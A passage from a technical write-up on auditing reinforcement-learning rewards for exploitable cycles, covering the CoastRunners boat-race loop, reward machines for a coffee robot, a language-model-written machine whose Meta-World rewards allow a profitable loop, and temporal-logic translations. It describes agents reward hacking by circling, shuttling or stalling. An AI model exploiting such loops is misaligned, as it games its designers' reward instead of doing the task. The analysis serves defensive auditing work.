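If wind or other boats make the result of a move uncertain, the graph may contain a cycle that the agent can't reliably follow. The right thing to look for is then an end component, which is a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. None of these actions can lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it.

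Suppose the boat can turn sharply or widely at Q, and a sharp turn has a 5 per cent chance of drifting into a current that carries it over the finish line. The lagoon with both turns is not an end component, but the lagoon with only the wide turn is. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, describe the standard way to find the maximal end components:

1. Treat every possible result of an action as an arrow, and group the states that can all reach one another.
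2. Delete every action that might lead out of its group.
3. Regroup what remains, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The second step deletes the sharp turn in the lagoon. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, though large models remain hard to solve. An earlier algorithm solved 149 of 368 benchmark models within a limit of 240 seconds each. Bansal and Singh's algorithm, which deletes actions earlier, solved 19 more.

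Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to compute the best average reward within each component. Every state in a maximal end component has the same best average, because the agent can move to the most profitable part and the cost of getting there vanishes in the long run. Let t_n(s) be the highest expected total over n steps from state s. Then

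t_n(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + expected value of t_{n−1} at the next state].

The increase t_n(s) − t_{n−1}(s) approaches the best average. Once the largest and smallest increases across the component differ by less than ε, every increase is within ε of that average.

In the small lagoon graph, however, the increases alternate between 10 and 20 forever, because the best cycle repeats every two moves. The usual remedy is to give the boat some chance of staying where it is at each move and adjust the rewards accordingly, which makes the increases converge. Linear programming also gives the answer in polynomial time, but Ashok and colleagues found it much slower on nearly every model they tried.

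A policy's long-run average reward is the sum of the average rewards in the maximal end components, each weighted by the probability that the agent ends up there. The computer can therefore shrink each component to a single state and work out which ones the agent should try to reach. For an audit, the list of components and their averages is at least as useful as the final number, because the designer can mark which components represent the intended task.

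This analysis can miss loops that eventually break. If each lagoon lap carries a 2 per cent risk of sinking, the boat can't circle forever, and its long-run average reward is zero. But on average it completes 49 laps and earns 1,470 points, without discounting, before it sinks. An auditor should therefore also compute expected totals or discounted returns.

### Loop or finish line: the discounted comparison

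Finishing the race ends the run, so its long-run average is zero no matter how large the finishing bonus is. Any loop with a positive average beats it on that measure. Most agents discount, though, which gives an early bonus a chance. Suppose a lap takes k steps and pays c points at its end. Repeating it forever is worth

cγᵏ + cγ²ᵏ + cγ³ᵏ + … = cγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ).

A bonus of G points for finishing at step T is worth γᵀG. For the lagoon, c = 30, k = 20 and T = 60. (The comparison ignores any targets on the way to the finish.)

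| γ | Loop | Finish, G = 100 | Finish, G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.98 | 60.3 | 29.8 | 89.3 |
| 0.99 | 134.8 | 54.7 | 164.1 |
| 0.995 | 284.5 | 74.0 | 222.1 |

Finishing gives a higher return than looping when Gγ⁴⁰(1 − γ²⁰) is greater than 30, where G is the finishing bonus and γ is the discount factor. The factor γ⁴⁰(1 − γ²⁰) has a maximum of 4/27, at γ of about 0.98, so if the bonus is below 202.5, as with G = 100, looping gives the higher return at every discount factor. With G = 300, finishing gives the higher return only for γ between about 0.957 and 0.993.

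The loop yields a higher return than finishing at both ends of the range of γ, but for different reasons. At low γ, the finish is too far away to be worth much, while the first lap's reward arrives after only 20 steps. Near γ = 1, the finish bonus approaches its full 300 points, but the value of the loop grows without limit.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why the ranking of two policies can change only finitely many times as the discount factor γ varies. In a finite MDP, the difference between the policies' values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is zero at only finitely many points unless the policies tie everywhere. The range of discount factors therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement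 learning* (2021) traces this result to Smallwood in 1966. Above a threshold that Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor, every policy that is optimal with discounting also has the best long-run average reward. In the choice between looping and finishing with G = 300, the threshold is about 0.993. An auditor can report these intervals instead of the optimal policy for a single γ, which helps if someone later changes the training settings.

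### Testing the usual repairs

For finishing to beat the loop, the bonus must be at least 247 points at γ = 0.99, about 384 at γ = 0.995, and nearly 1,600 at γ = 0.999. A bonus that works in one training run can therefore fail in another with a longer horizon.

Penalizing the boat p points for each step until it finishes changes the comparison between looping and finishing as much as adding pγ/(1 − γ) to the bonus. With G = 100 and a penalty of 1, looping is still better than finishing at every γ, because a lap earns 30 points and loses only 20 to the penalty. A penalty of 2 makes laps unprofitable. At γ = 0.99, looping is then worth about −63 and finishing about −35. But if the boat can end the run by crashing after five steps, crashing is worth about −10 and is the best policy.

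Çağatan and Zhao saw something similar in another gridworld, where an agent must cross an island to a goal and loses 1 point per step. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the run. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because shorter runs incur fewer penalties.

Making each target give a reward only once removes the endless loop but not always the detour. With G = 100 and γ = 0.99, one lap of the lagoon followed by the race has a return of about 69, compared with 55 for racing straight to the finish. A designer might accept the 20-step delay. The fix also makes the model larger, because the state must record which targets the boat has already hit. Three targets multiply the number of states by 8, and thirty multiply it by about a billion.

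Suppose a time limit ends the run after 100 steps and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. Five laps earn 150 points, which is more than a finishing bonus of 100 but less than one of 300. With either bonus, though, the agent earns even more by circling twice and then finishing on the last step. Only a limit below 80 steps rules out a lap before the finish, and that leaves little time for an inexperienced agent that needs more than 60 steps to finish. In the gridworld, where finishing a lap doesn't end the run, a limit cuts off both the loop and the laps, so the tie remains.

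With G = 300, a smaller discount factor γ helps only if it stays within the range found above, and with G = 100 it never helps. Heavy discounting can also prevent learning. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports using γ = 0.9 for the gridworld boat race because agents with heavier discounting gave too little weight to the next arrow tile and never learned to go round the track.

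### Building a graph that keeps the loop

All of these calculations need a graph. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build one for a children's board game, Orchard, in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The modeller writes code that lists the actions available in a state and their possible results. A program then starts from the opening position and follows every action until it finds no new states. The modellers left out the number of players and the fruit in the basket, because neither affects who wins. A small version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game has about 22,500.

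The modeller also has to keep the number of states finite, since an unlimited counter would make the program explore forever. The running score in CoastRunners is such a counter, but the modeller can leave it out because the rewards on the arrows already account for it.

The boat's position and the targets' timers are harder to leave out. A grid of 100 by 100 positions with 16 headings and 5 speeds gives 800,000 combinations. If each of the three targets takes 20 steps to reappear, their timers multiply this by 8,000, giving 6.4 billion states before we add other boats. Tools that explore only part of a model can sometimes help. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compared three tools and found that Storm, the program Volk and colleagues use, was fastest on every benchmark except one, where PET needed to explore only a very small part of the model.

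The auditor will usually simplify the graph, and how they do so can change the result. If they treat targets as gone for good once the boat hits them, the lagoon loop disappears and the audit misses the flaw. If they treat targets as always present, the boat can shuttle over a single target and collect 10 points every two steps. That loop doesn't exist in the game, and its average of 5 points per step is more than three times the real maximum.

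A compromise can also mislead. Suppose the model replaces each timer with a 1 in 20 chance per step that a missing target reappears. The average wait is still 20 steps, but the boat can no longer time its laps, and there is only about a 64 per cent chance that a target is back when the boat returns. At γ = 0.995, circling the lagoon is worth about 192 points in this model, less than the 222 for finishing with G = 300. With the real timers, circling is worth 284.

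It is safer to start with the model in which targets are always present, because it includes every loop the real game allows. The auditor can then add timers for the targets in each loop the search reports and rerun the search. Any loop the search still reports deserves attention, and the auditor can test it in the game by steering the boat along it by hand.

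## A delivery robot's reward machine: cycles in task automata

The designer of the boat race had to add a record of past hits to the state so that each target gave a reward only once. Many tasks need this kind of memory. A robot that enters an office should earn a reward only if it is carrying coffee it collected earlier, even though it stands in the same place either way. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping the memory in a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and emits rewards. The reward is then a small graph, often with fewer than ten states, which suits an auditor.

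### States, events and rewards

The definition starts with a set of events that the robot can detect, such as "cup in tray" or "at the office". A labelling function L looks at each step in the environment and returns the set of events that are true after it. In the version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one where every run starts.
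- F is a set of terminal states, which end the run. (The 2018 version had none.)
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of true events and gives the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the reward function. In a *simple* reward machine it takes the same two inputs and gives a number. In the general case it gives a whole reward function, which may also depend on the robot's position and action.

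A machine with one state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, it can distinguish histories that a regular expression can describe, such as "coffee, then office, with no broken decoration in between", but it can't count without limit. *Reward Machines* notes that designers can write a reward in other formal languages and translate it automatically, as *LTL and Beyond* proposes, so a check for reward machines also works for rewards written in those languages.

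Like the corridor patrol, one of the 2018 examples has an intended cycle. The robot visits four locations, and when it reaches the fourth, the reward machine gives a reward of 1 and returns to its initial state.

### Picking up coffee and dropping it

The original coffee task gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing before it. An agent that explores at random will rarely get that reward, so suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for picking up a cup.

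| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee | cup in tray | u₁ | 0.5 |
| u₁, carrying coffee | tray empty | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, carrying coffee | at the office | u₂, end of run | 1 |

Anything else leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing. The auditor can search for loops in three steps:

1. Split the machine into its strongly connected parts, or components. Here they are {u₀, u₁} and {u₂}.
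2. Set aside every transition from one component to another, because a run can take it only once. This removes the delivery.
3. If no remaining transition pays, stop, because no loop can collect reward. Otherwise, run one of the cycle searches from the boat race on each component.

The split takes time proportional to the number of transitions. In this machine, the pick-up still gives a reward after step 2, and the search finds the cycle from u₀ to u₁ and back, which earns 0.5 per lap. A complete delivery earns 1.5, so without discounting, a robot that keeps picking up coffee and dropping it earns more than that by its fourth pick-up.

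Adding a penalty of 0.5 for dropping the cup fixes this by bringing the total reward for a lap to zero. With discounting, a lap still earns slightly more than zero because the penalty comes after the reward. But the rewards alternate between +0.5 and −0.5, and each counts for less than the one before, so their sum never exceeds 0.5. A robot that delivers its first cup gets that 0.5 plus the delivery reward.

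The penalty can be too small or too large. A penalty of 0.3 still leaves a net reward of 0.2 per lap. If the penalty were above 2, a robot that accidentally drops half its cups would get more reward by never picking one up.

An auditor could use a calculation from *Reward Machines* for the same purpose. It treats the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any event as its action, and computes the value of each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these values to build shaping rewards, but an auditor can also use them to find the best event in each state. With γ = 0.9 and the original rewards, dropping the cup in u₁ is worth 2.37 and delivering it is worth 1. With the penalty, delivering is the best choice.

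### From the machine to the product

Searching the machine alone assumes that any event can happen at any time. This assumption makes the search sound for a simple reward machine that supplies all of the agent's reward. If the robot and the machine both return to where they were, the machine has completed one of its own cycles and given the rewards on that cycle. So if the machine has no profitable cycle, the robot has no profitable cycle in any building.

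The check can raise false alarms. If the tray locks when the robot takes a cup and opens only at the office, "tray empty" can never follow "cup in tray" before a delivery. The machine still contains the cycle, but no robot can follow it.

The product combines the two graphs, so each of its states is a pair of an environment state and a machine state. When the robot takes an action, the environment changes state, the labelling function outputs the events that occurred, and the machine updates its state based on those events. Rewards that depended on history in the environment depend only on the current step in the product, so the product is an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines a cycle in the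 product as a stretch of a run that starts and ends in the same environment state and the same machine state.

Suppose the kitchen, hall and office are in a row, and the robot can move to a neighbouring room, take a cup in the kitchen, or put its cup down anywhere. With three rooms, a full or empty tray and three machine states, there are 18 pairs. A robot that starts in the kitchen with an empty tray can reach only six of them:

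- an empty tray and u₀, in any of the three rooms;
- a full tray and u₁, in the kitchen or the hall;
- a full tray and u₂, in the office, which ends the run.

The first five form one strongly connected component. It contains a two-step loop in which the robot takes a cup and puts it down without leaving the kitchen. Repeating this loop forever gives a discounted return of 0.5/(1 − γ²), while delivering the first cup gives 0.5 + γ². The loop's return is higher whenever γ is above about 0.71. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.63, twice the delivery's 1.31.

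With the locking tray, the five states split into two components, one with three empty-tray states and the other with two full-tray states. The pick-up now leads from the empty-tray component to the full-tray one, so the robot can earn the 0.5 reward only once, and the alarm was false. The loop also disappears if the kitchen has only one cup and the robot can't pick it up again, provided the auditor includes the cup in the environment state.

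The product can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of machine states. It is small enough to check in the grid world that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for their coffee task, where 108 cells and four machine states give at most 432 pairs. A large environment is still as hard to handle as the boat race was. If actions have uncertain results, the auditor looks for end components in the product instead of cycles.

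### Unreliable sensors and random rewards

All of this assumes that the labelling function is correct. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that real event detectors, whether sensors or AI models, are rarely perfect.

Sensor errors can add loops to the product. Suppose the robot has the locking tray and the original rewards, but its tray sensor is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the robot waits in the kitchen with a full tray, the sensor eventually reads empty and the machine returns to u₀. The next correct reading moves it back to u₁ and gives another reward of 0.5. The robot collects this reward about once every 21 steps without doing anything. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a discounted return of about 2.4, compared with about 1 for delivering the cup. To catch this loop, the auditor has to add the sensor's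 errors to the product as random transitions. The 0.5 penalty for an empty tray removes this loop as well, because each false reading then subtracts as much as the next correct one adds.

Parac and colleagues train agents that allow for such errors. Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state and uses them to give the agent extra guiding rewards. It learned the machine from noisy data and did about as well as methods that started with a handwritten one. Such a system is harder to audit because the probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the product is no longer a finite graph.

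Random rewards are easier to handle. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, let each transition draw its reward from a probability distribution, as when a robot mines ore and sells it at a price that varies with purity and the market. They prove that two machines whose rewards have the same averages lead to the same optimal policy in a given environment. An auditor can therefore replace each distribution with its mean and run the usual search. If delivering a cup of coffee earns a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a penalty of 0.5 still removes the loop's average profit, although some individual laps will make a profit. An auditor with only samples of the rewards must estimate the means, and could miss a slightly profitable loop if the estimates are wrong.

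### Machines that language models write and review

Shehab and colleagues describe writing reward machines by hand as laborious and prone to errors. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write them. From a description of the task, one model writes the machine, the code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model, the critic, reviews the result, and the first revises it over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.

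The critic is instructed to check that the machine covers every relevant event, penalises lost progress and has no unreachable states or "unintentional loops". It is also instructed to make sure that the reward sizes "do not allow for reward hacking". The critic answers in prose, and no step in the procedure computes the total reward around a cycle.

The machines helped agents learn. On three long grid-world tasks with keys and doors, the agent with a reward machine reached nearly the maximum reward, while the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to gather wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

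People had to intervene in three of the seven groups of tasks. In one, the reward machine had no transition for dropping a key after picking it up. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards. In the third, a set of robot-arm tasks called Meta-World, agents learned to grasp the object but not to move it to its goal, and a person rescaled the rewards.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward, and the final reward is larger than anything an agent can collect without finishing, then a policy that is optimal with the machine is also optimal for the original task. They state that all their machines meet the condition on cycles, but report no algorithm that checks it. The machines in their appendix have at most six states, so a reader can add up the rewards in each cycle by hand.

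| Machine | Most profitable cycle, apart from waiting | Total per lap |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | pick up the key, drop it | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | pick up either key, drop it | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | pick up the key, drop it | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| KeyCorridor | none | – |
| Craftium (the Minecraft-like world) | none | – |
| Meta-World | approach the object, grasp it, let go | 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

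The Meta-World machine, as printed, breaks the condition. It has two routes to the "grasped" state. One gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, and the other gives 0.4 for grasping it straight away. Letting go returns the machine to its start and subtracts 0.4, which cancels the reward from the second route but leaves 0.2 from the first. Repeating the first cycle fifteen times gives 3.0, slightly more than the 2.9 for doing the task once. Every cycle would add up to zero if the reward for grasping after an approach were 0.2 instead of 0.4.

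Whether this flaw matters depends on the product. The loop looks feasible, because a hand that has just let go of an object is still near it. The comparison would also have to include discounting, the time limit and the task's own reward, which the agents received on top of the machine's. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report that any agent looped, and on most of the tasks their agents succeeded more often than agents without the machine. Still, the language models and the person who rescaled the rewards missed the loop, though adding up the rewards around its three states is enough to find it.

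The Craftium listing has a different kind of error. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamonds to transitions that don't exist, so a program following it literally would reward only wood. This is probably a misprint, since the agents learned the whole sequence. A cycle search would miss it, but a script would catch it by comparing the list of rewards with the list of transitions.

The search would also have missed that the agent could drop the key. If the machine has no transition for that event, it stays in the "has key" state after the key is gone, and there is no cycle to find. A reviewer who knows the task, whether a person or a language model, is better placed to notice that the event is possible. It makes sense to use both, with the reviewer looking for missing events and an algorithm adding up the reward around each cycle. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest formal verification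 as future work.

### Cycle searches in the literature

None of the papers in this section searches a reward machine for profitable cycles as an audit. *ARM-FM* comes closest, since it states the right condition and asks a language model to look for loops. Toro Icarte and colleagues supply the product and the calculation on the machine alone, and Corazza and colleagues justify using average rewards. Shehab and colleagues define cycles in the product for a proof about how much data they need to infer a machine. Any long enough run contains a cycle, which they can cut out without changing where the run ends. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) uses the same argument.

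*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes a loop that appeared in training. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while driving first to region A and then to region B. The reward machine gave 1 per step at the start, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents reached A and stayed there, collecting a total reward of around 800, compared with around 3,000 for agents that completed the task.

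The highest-reward cycle in this machine is staying in B, which is what the designer intended, so a search for only that cycle would have found no problem. The agents at A were stuck in a lower-reward cycle that they had found first. A list of every cycle with positive reward would at least have shown the designer that waiting at A gives a reward of 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the run if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps. In ten training runs with this addition, every agent learned to reach B.

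### Programs and richer languages

An environment often exists only as a program, and listing its states may be impractical. *A Denotational Product Construction for Temporal Verification of Effectful Higher-Order Programs* (Watanabe, Kori and colleagues, 2025) builds the product from the program's code. The program emits events as it runs, and an automaton defines which sequences of events to accept. The method adds the automaton's state to the program as an extra variable and updates it at each event. The whole history can then be checked by looking at the variable's final value.

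In their example, a program stops with probability 3/4 and otherwise flips a fair coin and starts again. The automaton accepts any run with at least one head. If p is the probability of acceptance, then p = ¼(½ + ½p), because a head guarantees acceptance and a tail returns the program to the start. This gives p = 1/7. For more complicated programs, including recursive ones, their verifier computes upper bounds on such probabilities and on the expected reward of accepted runs.

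Watanabe and colleagues do not apply the method to training rewards, and an auditor who did would run into its limits. The method counts only runs that terminate, so a run in which the robot loops forever does not count unless the program has a time limit. The verifier also handles only programs whose choices are random. The framework covers programs that make the best available choice, which are closer to a trained agent, but the paper does not automate that case.

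*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) makes reward machines more powerful by replacing the automaton with a specification that can store and compare numbers. In one test, an agent reads a number N on a grid, visits B and C, and then visits D N times. The specification worked for every N tested, up to 10. A rival method with counters failed above 3 because its designers had to define each number as a separate event and had stopped at 3.

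The drawback is that the specification may have infinitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues note that standard learning algorithms are then no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, and they leave open which questions about such specifications an algorithm can decide. Counting reward automata, the rival method, can carry out any computation if they have two or more counters, so by Rice's theorem no general algorithm can decide how they will behave.

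Stored numbers can also hide a loop from a cycle search. Suppose the coffee robot's specification gives a reward of 0.5 per cup and no penalty for a drop, and counts the cups so far. Each lap raises the count by one, so the combined state never repeats. The robot can collect 0.5 per lap forever, even though the product has no profitable cycle. If the reward doesn't depend on the count, the auditor can leave it out, like the running score in the boat race. Otherwise the auditor can cap the count, for example by treating all numbers above 100 as 100. The state then repeats once the count reaches the cap, and the search finds the loop.

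## A patrol robot's temporal logic goal: model checking the objective

A designer can still get the numbers in a reward machine wrong. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets the designer instead write a formula that describes the acceptable runs. The agent then aims to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. However, most learning algorithms need rewards, so a program has to translate the formula into rewards before training, and a bad translation can reintroduce exploitable loops.

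### The patrol as a formula

Suppose a robot must visit rooms A and B again and again and never enter a stairwell, C. In LTL, F means "eventually", G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". If *a* is true whenever the robot is in A, then F *a* requires a visit to A at some point. G F *a* requires that, at every moment, another visit is still to come, so the robot must keep returning. The whole task is

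G F *a* ∧ G F *b* ∧ G ¬*c*.

A run either satisfies this formula or doesn't, and the frequency of the visits makes no difference. A robot that visits each room once a year satisfies it, so a designer who wants hourly visits has to write that into the formula.

An endless loop was the flaw in the boat race, but it is the patrol robot's task, so the auditor has to check whether the loop with the highest reward also satisfies the formula.

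### From formula to automaton

A model checker first turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite runs and has some transitions marked as accepting. The automaton accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The patrol goal needs three automaton states, and any event not in the table leaves the state unchanged.

| Automaton state | Robot enters | Next state | Accepting? |
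|---|---|---|---|
| A next | A | B next | no |
| B next | B | A next | yes |
| A next or B next | C | failed | no |

The automaton takes the accepting transition once for every visit to A followed by a visit to B. It takes this transition infinitely often only if the robot keeps visiting both rooms and never enters C.

Some formulas are harder to translate, such as F G *a*, which requires the robot to reach A at some point and then stay there forever. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula, because the automaton would have to recognise the start of the final stay without seeing the future. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses limit-deterministic automata, which make one guess and are deterministic afterwards. The agent makes the guess as an extra action. If it guesses wrongly, that run fails, but the agent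 can learn to guess better in later runs.

### The highest probability of success

The patrol robot works in a small building:

- From the dock, a ramp takes it to the hall with probability 0.6, back to the dock with probability 0.3 and into C with probability 0.1.
- A lift at the dock takes it to the hall with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets stuck for good.
- From the hall, it can go to A or B.
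- In A or B, it can stay or return to the hall.
- A shortcut leads from A straight to B, but the robot falls into C with probability 0.05.

The robot can't leave C. Counting the stuck lift as a separate location gives six locations and three automaton states, so the product has at most 18 pairs. The robot can reach seven of them.

The auditor then looks for end components in the product and finds three maximal ones. The stuck lift and C are each an end component on their own. The third consists of A, B and the hall, with the hall counted twice because the robot may be due at either room. The shortcut isn't part of it, because it might lead to C. Only this third component contains the accepting transition, which makes it an accepting end component.

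Hahn and colleagues recall that under any policy, a run ends up in some end component with probability 1. Inside an accepting end component, the agent can keep taking the accepting transition forever. The highest probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

Let x be that probability at the dock. The robot can try the ramp again after sliding back, so the ramp gives x = 0.6 + 0.3x, or about 0.857, while the lift gives 0.8. A model checker usually finds the answer by starting at x = 0 and repeatedly choosing the better action, which yields 0.8, 0.84, 0.852, 0.8556 and so on. The first value comes from the lift and the later ones from the ramp.

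The designer learns from this that even a perfect agent will fail about one run in seven, and that a better ramp would help more than longer training.

### A reward for standing still

Suppose the designer skips the formula and instead gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step that ends in A or B. Patrolling takes the robot from A to the hall, to B, back to the hall and back to A, which earns 2 points in four steps. Staying in A earns 1 point per step. No step can earn more than that, so once the robot is in A, staying there is optimal at every discount factor.

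The auditor can check the reward against the formula by deleting the accepting transitions from the product and searching again for the highest average reward. If the average doesn't fall, some behaviour with the highest average reward violates the formula.

| Reward | Best average in the accepting component | After deleting accepting transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step ending in A or B | 1 | 1 |
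| 1 per step anywhere in the component | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per accepting transition | 0.25 | 0 |

The last reward passes, but the test only compares loops within one component and ignores discounting. At γ = 0.9, a robot in A that patrols through the hall has a return of 2.62, while one that always takes the shortcut has a return of 3.09. The shortcut patrol is certain to end in C eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. At γ = 0.99, the safe patrol through the hall has the higher return, 25.1 compared with 12.1.

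The ranking changes at γ = 0.95. Going through the hall delays everything afterwards by one step, which multiplies its value by γ, while taking the shortcut multiplies that value by 0.95, the chance of surviving. If the risk of falling were 1 in 1,000, the safe patrol would rank higher only for γ above 0.999.

Choosing between components can go wrong even without discounting. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is sure to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50 per cent chance of taking one at every step and a 50 per cent chance of never taking one. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the reward favours the second policy, which is worse.

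A more complete audit therefore computes the policies that are optimal for the reward at the discount factor used in training, then finds the lowest probability with which any of them satisfies the formula. If that probability is below the highest that any policy can achieve, which is 0.857 in this building, the reward is flawed.

### Two translations into rewards

Hahn and colleagues (2019) add an artificial final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is just below 1. Only the final state gives reward, so the agent maximises its chance of reaching it. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions forever reaches it with probability 1, however rarely it takes them. A run that settles in a loop without accepting transitions can reach it only through the accepting transitions it took earlier.

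Those earlier transitions are the weakness. Suppose another door at the dock always leads to an annex with its own A and B, where the robot can get from A to B only by a shortcut with a 5 per cent risk of falling. Patrolling the annex satisfies the formula with probability 0, but the robot completes 19 trips from A to B on average before it falls. With ζ = 0.5, it reaches the final state with probability 0.90 in the annex and 0.857 in the main building, so it chooses the annex. With ζ = 0.9, the probability in the annex falls to 0.66, and the robot correctly chooses the main building.

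Above some threshold, every ζ is guaranteed to give a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on how many accepting transitions a run can take before it settles, and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Both are unknown when the transition probabilities are unknown. If the risk in the annex were 1 in 1,000, even ζ = 0.99 would be too low. When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ works in theory, but Hahn and colleagues found that their learning algorithm needed a high ζ to tell two such choices apart in a model with 41 states.

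*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors instead of a final state. In each accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states, the reward is zero and the discount factor is γ. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must also approach 1, but much more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero. Each policy's value then approaches its probability of satisfying the formula.

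With both discount factors at 0.99, the safe patrol is worth only 0.25 from A, because three of its four steps shrink later rewards without adding any. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the safe patrol is worth 0.97 and the shortcut patrol 0.16. Their true probabilities of satisfying the goal are 1 and 0. Again, the guarantee holds only above a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities.

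Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that with the final-state method, which has no discounting, a standard algorithm such as Q-learning can settle on wrong values when the product contains end components. If every estimate starts at 1, for example, the algorithm may never lower any of them. The agent also usually reaches the final state late, so training needs long episodes. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, who invented the method, give the reward earlier in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) and show that this is equivalent to discounting more at accepting transitions.

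A correct translation can still be too hard to learn from. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), an agent on a 9 × 9 grid must visit colours in a set order. When the only reward came at the end, for satisfying the formula, none of 28 runs produced a successful policy, even in checks with up to 2 million episodes. Adding a potential-based shaping reward made all 28 succeed.

### Why the thresholds don't go away

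In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a better translation could avoid such thresholds. They call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. The translation may use the states, actions and labels, but it may not use the transition probabilities and must work whatever they are.

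They prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists, even for goals as simple as "eventually reach *b*" or "always stay safe". This holds even if rewards depend on the whole history, so a larger reward machine doesn't help. The shortcut is a small example of why. For any discount factor the designer picks, a small enough risk makes the shortcut score better than a one-step delay, even though a robot that keeps taking it is certain to fail eventually.

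Average rewards work better because they don't shrink with time. For "eventually reach *b*", a machine that gives 1 on every step after the first visit to *b* has an average reward equal to the probability of success. But Alur and colleagues show that for "visit *b* again and again", no machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. Such a machine has finitely many states and must give a higher average for *b* at every step than for no *b*. If *b* occurs very rarely, the average can be close to that for no *b*. A policy that is certain to keep visiting *b* forever, but rarely, then earns a lower average than a gamble that gives *b* at every step with a probability just below 1.

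Earlier work left open whether a machine that also takes the environment's states and actions as input could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can. The machine needs memory because, without it, a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once and then wait at home would get the same average reward if it never went to the station.

The construction also prevents the robot from exploiting the loop in room A. Giving 1 for every step in an accepting end component would also reward any smaller loops inside it that never accept, such as staying in A. The machine therefore selects smaller accepting components with only one action per state. In the building, one of these is the circuit from A through the hall to B and back through the hall to A. Only a robot that eventually repeats such a circuit forever gets an average reward of 1.

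### Learning from finite samples

The 2024 result guarantees that an agent can find the best policy in the limit, but doesn't bound how long this will take. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show why no general bound is possible. They use a standard criterion called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). It requires the learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that it can calculate in advance, without knowing the transition probabilities.

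Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In each, one action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the learner sees one of these rare events, it can only guess. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

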